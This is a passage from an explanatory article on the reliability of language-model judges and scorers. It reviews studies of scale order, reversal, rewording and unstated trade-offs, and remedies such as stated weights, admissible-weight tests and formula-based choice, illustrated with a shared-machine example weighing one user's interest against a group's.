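If a model estimates p at 0.2 and still chooses to diagnose rather than rule out, its choice implies that a missed case is more than 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as bad as a false alarm. If it estimates p at 0.5, the same choice implies only a ratio above 1. Yamin and colleagues fitted the penalties that best explained many such choices, allowing for some randomness. Only the ratios between the penalties are meaningful, because multiplying the penalties and the randomness by the same number leaves the choices unchanged.

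They also asked the models to state their own cost ratios, then counted how often a model's decision was the best one given its stated probability and a set of costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, when the prompt included the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
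| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

Picking one of the three options at random would match a decision a third of the time, so the costs reported by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning predicted its decisions less accurately than chance. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because the researchers estimated them from the same decisions used to test them. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, which is easy to fit. But a gap of 58 percentage points for one model is too large to dismiss for these reasons. Asking about a specific patient did not reliably make the reported costs more accurate.

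Yamin and colleagues then stated the costs in the prompt and asked the models to apply them. The implied ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often undershot or overshot the target, and sometimes moved the wrong way. An operator who writes "give the group's interest a weight of 40 percent" in a prompt may have the same problem. Code that computes V from separate private and group scores applies the stated λ exactly, though the scores can still be wrong.

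Giving a model a probability also changed more than its beliefs. When the prompt included the model's own earlier estimate, the model deferred less often, as if the penalty for deferring had risen, although the estimate came from the same evidence. When the prompt included the true probability, predictions of the benefit that assumed only the model's belief had changed had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefit. The correlation was 0.75 when the predictions also allowed for the change in the implied penalties. In a system that shows a model the scores and lets it make the final choice, adding a number to the prompt could likewise change how the model weighs private against group utility.

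## Experiments that reword, reorder or reverse the rule

An operator can test a model's scores without knowing the correct ones by changing the scoring rule and keeping the actions the same. If the new rule means the same as the old one, for example because it only reorders the anchors, the scores should not change. If it means the opposite, the scores should reverse.

Most experiments of this kind use LLM judges that grade summaries, essays or chatbot replies. Applying the results to actions assumes that a rule's layout and wording affect a model in much the same way whatever it scores. This is plausible for effects such as a preference for the last option in a list, because the list looks the same in both cases. The size of the effects is less likely to carry over. A judge can read the whole text it grades, but a model that scores an action has to predict the outcome, and its less certain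 estimates may be easier to shift.

### When a changed score changes the action

On the shared machine at λ = 0.4, running half the job leads running all of it by 6.6 to 6.2. Suppose a new wording changes only the group scores, by g(a) for action a and g(b) for action b. If a was ahead by D, then b overtakes it when

λ·(g(b) − g(a)) > D.

Half the job leads by 0.4, so the full job overtakes it if the full job's group score gains more than 1 point on half the job's. The table shows V for each action after some possible changes.

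| Change in the group scores | Full job | Half | Wait | Give up slot | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 4.2 | half |
| All rise by 1 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.6 | half |
| Only waiting rises, by 2 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 4.2 | half |
| Only half the job falls, by 2 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 4.2 | full job |
| The model reads the scale upside down | 8.6 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 | full job |

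As with systematic errors, only an unequal shift can change the choice, and it has to be large enough and affect the leading actions.

Whole-number scores can turn an equal shift into an unequal one. Suppose the model's underlying estimates for two actions are 5.6 and 6.4, so both get a 6. If a new wording raises both estimates by 0.2, one action still gets a 6 and the other gets a 7. The top of the scale has a similar effect, because an action that already has a 10 can't score higher.

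Many studies report the average shift in scores or the share of scores that changed. Neither figure shows whether a different candidate action would have been chosen.

### The order and labels of the scores

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, started with a prompt that described the scores from 1 to 5 in ascending order. Other versions listed the descriptions from 5 down to 1, shuffled them, replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, or added an example answer with a score of 5. The table shows how many scores changed on 2,780 chatbot responses.

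| Judge | Descending order | Shuffled order | Letters | Roman numerals | Example answer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% | 38% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% | 36% |

Most changes were small. When the descending order changed one of GPT-4o's scores, the score moved by about 1.2 points on average.

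These percentages may overstate the effect of the wording, because Li and colleagues did not report how often a score changed when they sent the same prompt twice. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0, but that doesn't guarantee identical answers. In a later study with other judges, described below, between 2 and 36 percent of scores changed when the same prompt was repeated.

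A score can also change without getting worse. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human ratings of the same responses was 0.57 with the ascending order, 0.58 with the descending order and 0.59 with the shuffled one. Shuffling raised GPT-4o's rank correlation on three of four datasets in Li and colleagues' results, although they advise against it because they think it harms accuracy in all judges.

The example answer adds information, so it should change some scores. The judges agreed best with human raters when the example was a top answer. When the example scored between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give other answers similar scores. An operator who adds "waiting until night scores 4" to a group prompt might therefore pull the other actions' scores toward 4. That would compress the group scores, which has the same effect as lowering λ.

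*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric as a multiple-choice question and tests whether judges favour options in certain positions. It presents a five-point rubric in ten orders, the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and the five rotations of 5-4-3-2-1, so that each score appears twice in each position. A judge that ignores position should pick each position 20 percent of the time, whether it scores generously or harshly.

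Six open-weight judges (models that anyone can download) rated news summaries this way. Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31 percent of the time and the first 12 percent. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, picking it 28 percent of the time and the last 17 percent. GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20 percent. As with payoff scaling, no single correction would work for every model.

Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference, and neither a higher temperature nor more reasoning removed the bias. The number of options mattered more. In five of the six judges, position had less influence on rubrics with three or five scores than on those with two or nine, which is a reason for caution about 0-to-10 scales that describe every score.

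When one prompt asks for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues found an effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst position was 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the dataset. For example, when Qwen3.5-9B rated stories on how engaging they were, its scores were 0.52 points above its usual average if that criterion came first and 0.25 points below if it came fourth. An operator who asks for the private and the group score in one prompt could see a similar effect, but can avoid it by using separate prompts, like the two for Dana's job.

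These gaps are averages over many texts, so they could consist largely of equal shifts in every candidate's score. Such shifts are harmless when an agent only compares candidates, but they matter more if it acts only when a score is above a threshold.

### Turning the scale upside down

A rating scale can be reversed without changing what it measures. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges a rubric in which 5 meant excellent and a reversed version in which 1 did. They subtracted each reversed score from 6 so that the two sets could be compared. For example, a summary that normally gets a 4 should get a 2 on the reversed scale, which converts back to 4. They also sent the normal prompt a second time to see how many scores would have changed anyway.

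Here are the results for four of the judges on news summaries:

| Judge | Same score when the prompt was repeated | Same score when the scale was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% |

Gemma-4-31B almost always gave the same scores when the prompt was repeated, and reversing the scale lowered its agreement by 17 percentage points. The drop for GPT-5.4 was about 4 points, although the two models look equally reliable on the reversed scale alone. With gpt-oss-120B, most of the disagreement was noise.

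Reversal reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five datasets, and by more than 2 points in 30. The largest drop, 33 points, was on the only dataset with a ten-point scale. Exact agreement is harder to reach when there are more possible scores, so this drop does not show that longer scales are worse.

The effect also depended on the criterion. For six of the seven judges, the drop was smallest on consistency, meaning whether a summary's claims match the source. It was larger on coherence and relevance, which require an overall judgement. Kim and colleagues hypothesise that a judge relies less on the numbers when it has something definite to check, though safety was an exception. If the hypothesis holds for actions, "how many of the ten people finish on time" should get more stable answers than "how well does this serve the group".

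### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made smaller changes. They put typos into five prominent words of the prompt, added three line breaks, or replaced five verbs and adjectives with synonyms. Seven judges then rated summaries, conversations, chatbot replies and images.

The researchers analysed the scores with a method from educational testing. It assumes that each text j has one hidden quality θⱼ, and that each version p of the prompt turns this quality into scores in its own way:

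P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ))).

Here βₚₖ is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring k or more, and αₚ is how sharply the version separates good texts from bad ones. For each version, the researchers measured how much the hidden quality varies among texts with the same score. They then divided the standard deviation of this figure across the four versions by its mean to get C_V, and accepted values up to 0.10.

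All seven judges exceeded that limit on at least one criterion. GPT-4o's values for summaries were 0.05 for relevance and consistency and 0.06 for fluency, but 0.29 for coherence. GPT-4o-mini's values ranged from 0.04 for relevance to 0.92 for consistency. For images, the values ranged from 0.16 to 1.32 across all judges.

A low C_V does not show that every text kept its score. If a typo raised every score by one point, the same texts would still share a score and C_V would not change. Missing such a shift does little harm here, since an equal shift doesn't change the choice.

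More detailed instructions generally lowered C_V, while asking the judge to reason first had mixed effects. On the naturalness of conversations, GPT-4o's C_V fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions and to 0.01 when it also reasoned. But reasoning made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five conversation criteria, and its C_V on naturalness rose from 0.21 to 0.47.

Choi and colleagues left out complete rewording because they regard a rewritten prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. Their approach is a sensible way to check whether a prompt is robust to small edits, but it doesn't show whether "serves the group" and "benefits everyone affected" would lead to the same action. Kwon and colleagues' test with synonyms for "stubborn" is closer to that question, but it covered only one concept and an old model.

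### How often the winner changes

Xu and colleagues also tested whether averaging scores over the ten balanced orders changed which response came out best. Each prompt had four candidate responses, the same as the number of actions on the shared machine. The table shows how often the best response differed from the one picked with the descriptions in a fixed order.

| Judge | Chat, several turns | Chat, one turn | News summaries |
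|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15% | 29% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21% | 36% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29% | 16% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24% | 16% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18% | 25% | 33% |

Two winners picked at random would differ 75 percent of the time, so a difference in 15 to 41 percent of cases is well below chance but still large for a cosmetic change.

Ties probably explain some of these changes in the winner. On a five-point scale, two of four candidates will often share the top score, and averaging over ten orders usually breaks the tie. Xu and colleagues do not state how they broke ties. The results for GPT-OSS-120B support this explanation, because it had almost no preference for any position and still changed its winner in 21 to 38 percent of cases. Xu and colleagues attribute those changes to variation between the scores of individual responses.

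Ford and colleagues found fewer reversals in their price audit, but they left out those that noise could easily explain. We can't tell from either study how often two differently worded group prompts would make an agent act differently.

Averaging over many texts does not always remove the problem either. Kim and colleagues ranked chatbots by their mean scores on one dataset, and for two of the seven judges, reversing the scale changed which chatbot came first.

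### Reversing what counts as good

If a rule is reversed so that it penalizes what it used to reward, a judge should change its verdict on the same answer. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* using HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians. They sampled 1,000 conversations and had a language model, Mistral-7B, reverse one criterion for each, leaving the conversation and the answer unchanged. The judge had to decide whether the answer met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one.

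The verdict reversed in only 16.8 percent of cases when Gemma (7 billion parameters) had written the answers and in 32.2 percent when LLaMA (8 billion) had. The judge in both cases was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also a small model. Bagaria and colleagues did not repeat the test with a stronger judge.

A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would have reversed half of them. This judge reversed fewer because it mostly answered "not met". For Gemma's answers, 824 of the 1,000 verdicts were "not met" under both versions, and 8 were "met" under both. For LLaMA's answers, the figures were 646 and 31.

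Some of these double refusals may have been correct. If one criterion requires the right dose of a drug and its opposite requires a wrong dose, an answer that mentions no dose meets neither. The researchers checked by hand that the two criteria in each pair had opposite meanings, but opposites do not always cover every possible answer. The 16.8 percent is therefore a lower limit on how often the judge responded correctly.

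A second experiment avoids part of this problem by keeping the criterion and changing the answer. Mistral-7B wrote one answer that should meet the criterion and one that should fail it. In 493 such pairs, the judge told the answers apart correctly 38 percent of the time, reversed them 18 percent of the time, and gave both the same verdict 44 percent of the time. Deciding each verdict by coin toss would give 25, 25 and 50 percent. This judge was weak at the task, although some of the answers may have been unsuitable even though the researchers inspected them.

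Indirect evidence suggests that stronger models do better. In Kim and colleagues' test, a judge that ignored the reversed scale would have agreed with itself only on texts it scored 3. GPT-5.4 agreed with itself on 82 percent of the summary scores, so it followed the new scale most of the time. However, a reversed scale may be easier to follow than a reversed meaning of "good". When Yamin and colleagues changed the penalties in their medical prompts, the models usually moved in the right direction but often by the wrong amount.

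On the shared machine, a judge like Qwen2.5-7B could give all four actions the same low group score whatever the rule. The private scores would then determine the choice, and the agent would run the full job at any λ below 1. An operator can check for this by asking in one prompt how much an action benefits the group and in another, with the anchors reversed, how much it harms the group. The two scores for each action should add up to about 10.

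Bagaria and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88, where guessing gives 0.5. They take this as a warning that the wording of a criterion influences the verdict, but some criteria may also be harder to meet than others. Either way, all candidate actions are scored under the same rule, so a general tendency toward low scores would not favour any of them.

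### Replacing the words with a formula

A formula might leave a model less room for interpretation than an instruction like "balance Dana's interests and the group's", which the model may interpret differently when the wording changes. In *UtilityMax Prompting*, Marom (2026) proposes a prompt that names each objective as a random variable and tells the model to maximize an expected utility. The model has to propose candidate answers, estimate the expected value of each variable for every candidate, combine the estimates with the formula and return the best answer.

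Marom tested the method on film recommendations. Each model saw the first 100 films a user had rated and picked 10 from the next 50 the user had watched. The user wanted films that were both comedies and romances. One prompt mentioned this as a mood, a stricter one forbade other genres, and the third used the formula. The experiment covered 20 users with 20 queries each. Marom reports that the formula consistently improved the recommendations of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, measured by how many of the recommended films were suitable and how high those films ranked.

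Unlike the other two prompts, the formula prompt also tells the model to list candidates and estimate each objective separately. Any of these steps could have improved the recommendations. The wording may also still matter, since the prompt has to describe each variable in words.

Marom therefore advises replacing vague terms with observable events. "The user is happy with the product" becomes "the user opens the app at least three times in the next week". On the shared machine, "serves the group" could become "the number of the ten people whose jobs finish by six o'clock". The narrower question should be easier to answer consistently, but it leaves out other considerations, such as how urgently someone needed the result.

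The designer also has to decide how to combine the variables. Marom multiplies conditions that must all hold and adds those that can make up for one another. With the original scores on the shared machine, multiplying P by G gives 18 for the full job, 42 for half of it, 32 for waiting and 9 for giving up the slot, so half the job scores highest. A weighted sum with λ = 0.7 would choose waiting. The product has no λ, but it still trades P against G in a way the operator may not have intended.

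Multiplying separate estimates is correct only if the variables are independent once the action is fixed. Suppose a machine is equally likely to keep running or crash, and an action gives both Dana and the group a 10 if it runs and a 0 if it crashes. Each expected score is 5, so their product is 25, but the product of the actual scores is 100 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 50. Dana is part of the group and depends on the same machine, so a formula that multiplies her score by the group's could undervalue such an action. The weighted sum avoids this problem because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages.

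### What the remedies gain

Averaging scores over several orders reduces position bias and takes few extra calls. Xu and colleagues compared ten balanced orders with ten calls that all used the same order. The balanced orders agreed measurably better with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and never measurably worse. The largest gain in correlation was 0.08. Ten random orders worked about as well as the balanced ones. Three orders achieved 70 percent of the gain and five achieved 87 percent, while repeating a single order ten times achieved only 8 percent. At temperature 0 the repeated calls return almost the same answer, so there is little noise to average out.

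Scoring four actions on two objectives takes 8 calls with one order and 24 with three. An operator should use the same orders for every action, because otherwise an action could score highest just because its order was favourable.

Worked examples can also help. In Xu and colleagues' tests, two reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced the influence of position by about a third. Li and colleagues similarly found that a top-scoring example improved accuracy. However, an example from the middle of the scale can pull other scores toward its own.

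In Kim and colleagues' study, averaging scores from the normal and the reversed scale agreed better with human ratings than a single normal score in 13 of 14 combinations. Because any second call reduces noise, the researchers also compared this average with two calls in the same direction. Mixing directions was not clearly better than both alternatives (two normal calls and two reversed calls) in any of 20 combinations. For Gemma-4-31B on one dataset, mixing was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than two normal calls but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed ones, so using the reversed scale alone would have done almost as well. Averaging cancels a bias completely only if the bias is equally strong in both directions and has opposite signs.

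The mean of a model's score distribution did better than the most likely score in about three quarters of Wang, Zhang and Choi's cases, and it also avoids the jumps that rounding causes. But it can't remove a shift that the prompt produces, because every probability comes from that one prompt. An operator can also run the prompt in several orders and average the means.

A more elaborate remedy is to fix the interpretation of the rule in advance. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn a rubric into a checklist once, then use that checklist for every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and must cite evidence from the text. The program checks this evidence where possible. Finally, a statistical model trained on 200 human-scored examples converts the results to the human scale.

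On student essays with GPT-4o as the judge, this method's agreement with human scores was 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.49 for four other methods. Agreement was measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalizes large errors more. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the method reached 0.68, compared with 0.20 to 0.42 for the others. The other methods lacked the calibration step in this comparison, which accounts for some of the difference. Hong and colleagues report that calibration alone does not explain the gains, and that the method's scores were more stable when they reworded the rubric without changing its meaning. On a set of summaries, however, a simpler checklist did better with Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.26 compared with 0.21.

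Fixing a checklist keeps the model from reading the rule differently for each candidate, but a mistake in the checklist then affects every decision. A different wording of the rule could also lead to a different checklist. Calibration would be particularly useful for the shared machine, because it could correct group scores that are too close together. The operator would first need perhaps 200 actions that people had already rated for their value to the group.

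## Rules that do not say how private and group interests trade off

Suppose an operator sends a model the four actions on the shared machine, the anchors for both objectives and the instruction "consider Dana's interests and the group's, and choose the better action". Suppose also that the model scores every action correctly. Running the full job now is better for Dana (9 against 7), and running half of it is better for the group (6 against 2). The instruction doesn't determine which difference matters more, so if the model answers "half now", it has added a trade-off that the operator didn't choose.

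*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* uses the term "silent value completion" for naming a winner without stating the extra premise needed to reach that verdict. The term describes only the answer, not the model's reasoning or intentions.

### A test for whether the rule decides

An operator who can't name an exact λ may still be able to name a range. The weights that the rule allows are its admissible weights, and the test uses them in three steps:

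1. List the admissible weights.
2. Compute the smallest and the largest difference in combined score between two actions over those weights.
3. Declare a winner only if both differences are above zero or both are below it.

For half now against the full job, the difference is

V(half) − V(full) = (7 − λ) − (9 − 7λ) = 6λ − 2.

This is a straight line in λ, so the smallest and largest values are at the ends of the range.

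| Admissible λ | Smallest difference | Largest difference | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −2.0 | 4.0 | none |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.0 | none |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | half now |

The test can rule out some actions even when it doesn't identify a single best one. For λ between 0.2 and 0.5, half now beats waiting by at least 0.5 points and beats giving up the slot by at least 1.5. That leaves half now and the full job, and the operator only has to decide whether λ is above or below 1/3. For λ between 0.4 and 0.6, half now beats the full job but ties with waiting at exactly 0.6, so it beats all three alternatives only if the range ends below 0.6.

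With more than two criteria, each has its own weight, and linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds the two extremes. The paper proves that narrowing the range can settle an open comparison but never reverses an existing verdict, and that no other rule that respects all the admissible weights can settle more comparisons.

The test assumes that the scores are correct, but the same calculation can allow for errors. Half now leads the full job by 4 group points. If the true gap could be anywhere from 3 to 5, then for λ between 0.4 and 0.6 the difference in V runs from 0 to 2.2. Half now therefore no longer wins in every case, since the two options tie at the low end.

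### What models do when criteria conflict

The same researchers built TradeoffBench to test whether models withhold a verdict when the rule requires it. A program wrote short answers to simple tasks, such as which of two numbers is larger, and checked each answer for correctness, completeness, format, brevity and a required word. This produced 4,200 pairs of answers. In 2,566 pairs, one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In 289, the two were equal on all five. The other 1,345 were conflicts, in which each answer was better than the other on at least one criterion.

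In the main test, the models received a list of five entries, each showing which answer one criterion favoured, if any, but not the answers themselves. The prompt's instructions were to name a winner only if no criterion favoured the other answer, and to label every conflict "underdetermined". They explicitly prohibited inferring weights or priorities and going by the majority of criteria.

Six open-weight models, running without reasoning, got every clear case right, but they also named winners in some conflicts. Mistral-Small-24B did so in 9 percent of conflicts, GLM-4-9B in 81 percent, and the other four models in 10 to 26 percent.

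The researchers then swapped the two answers in every pair. Many choices depended on position. GLM picked whichever answer came first in 766 pairs, and Mistral never picked the same answer in both orders. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed the same after the swap, and all of them went to the answer that was better on more criteria, which is the majority rule that the prompt had banned. None of the 518 conflicts in which each answer was better on the same number of criteria produced a stable choice. The 577 choices involve only 282 different pairs, because several models often made the same choice, so they are not 577 independent results.

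Counting criteria cannot settle a conflict between one private score and one group score. But if the operator's rubric has one criterion for Dana's result and three for the group's, half now could beat the full job by three criteria to one. A model that counts criteria would then choose half now, however much Dana lost. The operator would have given the group's interest more weight by describing it in more detail.

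Reasoning almost eliminated the violations. The researchers gave three models every possible combination of five entries, in three formats and both orders. With reasoning, the models named a winner in 2 of 9,720 conflict judgements. Without it, they did so in 2,075, or 21 percent. Without reasoning, the format also had a large effect. Qwen3-8B named winners in 79 percent of conflicts when the entries were words, 28 percent when they were the numbers 1, 0 and −1, and 8 percent when they were in a table.

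Reasoning helps a model follow a rule, but it can't supply a trade-off that the rule leaves out. In a test of this, GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, read the answers themselves. It saw 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, for a total of 400 conflicts. It never named a winner when the prompt contained the explicit rule, but it named one in 176 cases when the prompt asked only for a comparison on the five criteria and an overall assessment. In 119 of those cases (29.8 percent of all 400), it did not state the premise it had added to choose a winner. It stated the premise in 52 cases, most often that one answer was better on more criteria, and 5 cases were ambiguous.

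Naming a winner broke no instruction here, since the prompt allowed it. But nobody reading the 119 answers could tell which trade-off had produced the verdict. How often the model named a winner depended heavily on how many criteria were on each side:

| Criteria for each answer | Conflicts | Winner named |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 against 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 against 1 | 156 | 66% |
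| 3 against 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 against 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 against 1 | 24 | 96% |

Cases with one criterion on each side are the closest match to private against group utility, and in these the model nearly always declined to choose. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent often can't answer "underdetermined" when it has to act. The criteria were also pass or fail, so the model had no sizes to weigh, whereas scores such as 9 against 7 and 2 against 6 may lead it to choose. However, in a smaller test with ordinary chatbot replies, the model stated its premises more often, in 29 of 36 such verdicts.

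### Stating the weight and using a formula

The simplest remedy is to state the trade-off weight λ, preferably in code rather than in the prompt, because the models in Yamin and colleagues' medical tests often misapplied the costs they were given.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a paper on training models with rubrics, distinguishes two approaches. In explicit aggregation, an LLM judge assesses each criterion and a formula combines the results. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives all the criteria, with their importance described in words, and returns one score. Implicit aggregation spares the designer from tuning weights by hand, but the weights the judge actually applies are unknown.

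A formula can also contain weights that nobody thought about. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), rubric-based judges typically weight all criteria equally, so a doubtful judgement about tone counts as much as a near-certain one about length. Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that even when a judge correctly separates good answers from bad ones on every criterion, the gaps between scores can be wider on some criteria, and those criteria then contribute more to the total. In the shared machine example, the group scores were compressed and so contributed less.

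In text grading, the choice of weights may not matter much. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the judgements on each criterion fixed and changed only how a program weighted and combined them. No method was consistently better, and one alternative gained just 0.27 percentage points in one setting. A likely reason is that the better text often scores higher on most criteria, so it ranks first under many different weights. That reason would not apply to the shared machine, where private and group interests conflict in every pair of actions.

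Scoring the components separately makes the trade-off visible, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate. When GPT-6.1-sol compared chatbot replies on three criteria, its balanced agreement with human raters was 52.2 percent when it judged only the criteria and 51.7 percent when it also gave a verdict, a difference well within chance. Guessing would give about 33 percent. An audit of human ratings in the MultiPref dataset also confirms that a formula can work perfectly on the wrong person's scores.

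### Declaring part of the weight

An operator may be unable to choose a single weight but willing to rule out extreme ones. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* tests this on the HUMAINE dataset, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two anonymous chatbots side by side. Each person judged which chatbot was better on task performance, communication style, conversational flow, and trust and safety, then picked an overall winner or a tie.

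The test applied several rules to each person's four judgements and checked whether the result matched that person's overall choice. With no declared weights, a chatbot won only if no criterion favoured the other. This rule settled 78.0 percent of 30,425 comparisons. Requiring every weight to be between 0.2 and 0.4 raised the share to 80.5 percent.

All the added comparisons set three criteria against one. The single criterion can weigh at most 0.4, so the other three together weigh at least 0.6 and win. When two criteria conflict with one and the fourth is tied, both sides can weigh 0.4, so the rule does not determine a winner. Exactly equal weights settle these conflicts too, bringing the total settled to 87.8 percent.

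| Type of comparison | Comparisons settled | With a clear overall choice by the person | Verdict opposed that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criterion on the other side | 23,732 | 22,437 | 0.9% |
| Three against one | 756 | 723 | 3.9% |
| Two against one, one tied | 2,222 | 2,002 | 13.1% |

Partly declared weights therefore settled only a few more cases, and less reliably than the original rule. Equal weights settled many more, but got about one in eight of the hardest wrong. Equal weights also could not settle conflicts between just two criteria, because both sides then weigh the same, and this is the type of conflict closest to private against group utility.

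These error rates may be lower than an agent's would be. The same person made all five judgements about a conversation and may have adjusted those on the four criteria to fit an overall impression. Petrova and colleagues also report ties in 65 percent of the judgements on trust and safety, compared with 10 percent of the overall ones, so the judgement on that criterion often could not conflict with the others.

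The range of allowed weights can differ by criterion. In another version, the weight of trust and safety could go up to 0.55, enough to outweigh the other three criteria combined. The rule then withheld a verdict in the 238 cases where trust and safety alone opposed the majority, which reduced the number of wrong verdicts from 224 to 210. An operator could use the same method to keep Dana or the group from being outvoted.

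People who can't state a range can choose between examples instead. If the operator prefers half now to the full job, λ must be above 1/3. If the operator also prefers half now to waiting, λ must be below 0.6. The researchers tried this with 80 human raters, using up to four of each rater's earlier choices in conflicts. For two raters, no set of weights fitted the answers. The narrower ranges settled 110 more of 4,847 later comparisons. Of these 110, 106 had a clear overall choice, and the ranges gave the wrong answer for 16 of them (15 percent). A few past choices are therefore a poor guide to how someone will settle the next conflict.

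### Asking a person

Deferring to a person works best when limited to the cases the rule leaves open. On HUMAINE, the two-against-one conflicts made up 8.3 percent of the equal-weight verdicts but contained 263 of the 487 errors (54 percent). A reviewer who checked only those conflicts would see all 263, though the researchers did not test how many a reviewer would correct. A statistical model trained on earlier errors found about as many with the same amount of review.

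For an agent, asking also takes time. If Dana's slot passes before the operator answers, the agent has in effect chosen to wait. So the operator needs to specify what the agent does in the meantime, and that default will favour either Dana or the group.

### Separating the options from the choice

Some systems use a language model to produce the options and a formula to choose among them. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) presents one called the Social Choice Language Model, built for a health programme in India that sends recorded messages to new and expectant mothers. Health workers can call only some of the mothers each week to encourage them to listen. A worker might ask the system to prioritize both low-income and older mothers, but a plan that is best for one group may do little for the other.

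The system works in three steps:

1. A language model writes 20 reward functions, which are short programs that set how much it is worth to help each person. A planning algorithm turns each one into a schedule of calls.
2. A scorer rates every candidate on each of the worker's requests separately. The scorer is either a simulation of the schedule or a language model that gives a rating from 1 to 5.
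3. A welfare function chosen by the user, such as the sum, product or minimum of the scores, picks the winner. The user can also give each request a weight.

Verma and colleagues compared this with an earlier system in which the language model itself picked the best candidate. That model sometimes strongly favoured one group, and sometimes picked a candidate that was worse for both groups than another on the list, which cannot be the best choice for any λ between 0 and 1. With the simulation as scorer, the new system did better on both the total gain of the two groups and the smaller of their gains, whichever welfare function it used. With the language model as scorer, its advantage was smaller. Adding examples of good reasoning to the older system's prompt helped little.

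In another experiment, the user also asked the system not to shift benefits between other groups that the request didn't mention.

| Who chooses | Extra request | Summed gain of prioritized groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | no | 6.8% | 0.30 |
| Language model | yes | −0.3% | 0.28 |
| Formula | no | 13.1% | 0.32 |
| Formula | yes | 15.4% | 0.10 |

When the language model made the choice, the extra sentence removed the gain and barely reduced the shift. When the formula made it, adding the extra request as another score cut the shift by two thirds. The experiments used an early version of Google's Gemini Pro, and a current model might handle the longer request better. They were also simulations that combined real data about the mothers with invented effects of the calls.

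Verma and colleagues prove that if every score is between α and 1/α times its true value, the chosen candidate's welfare is at most a fraction 1 − α² below the best, which is 19 percent for α = 0.9. The same proof works for a weighted sum like V. On the shared machine at λ = 0.4, the best action, half now, has a V of 6.6, so the guarantee rules out only actions with a V below about 5.3. The agent could still choose the full job (6.2) or waiting (5.6).

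### When an unstated judgement may be good enough

Arguably, an unstated trade-off does no harm if it is the one people want. People rarely state their weights either, and a model that notices an urgent deadline might choose better than any λ fixed in advance. The HUMAINE results partly support this. A model that silently followed the majority of criteria would usually agree with the person, because equal weights led to the opposite verdict in only 1.9 percent of cases with a clear choice. But most of those cases were easy, and the figure was 13.1 percent when the criteria split two against one.

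There may also be no single judgement to match. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* examined 23 pairs of chatbot replies where four raters agreed on which reply was better on each criterion, but different criteria favoured different replies. In seven of these pairs, some raters preferred one reply overall and others preferred the other.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured which principles people and models put first when principles conflict. The priorities of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed significantly from those in human preference data. Reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences, came much closer after training on such data. Training can therefore bring a model's unstated priorities close to people's, but the three general-purpose models, now old, did not share those priorities by default.

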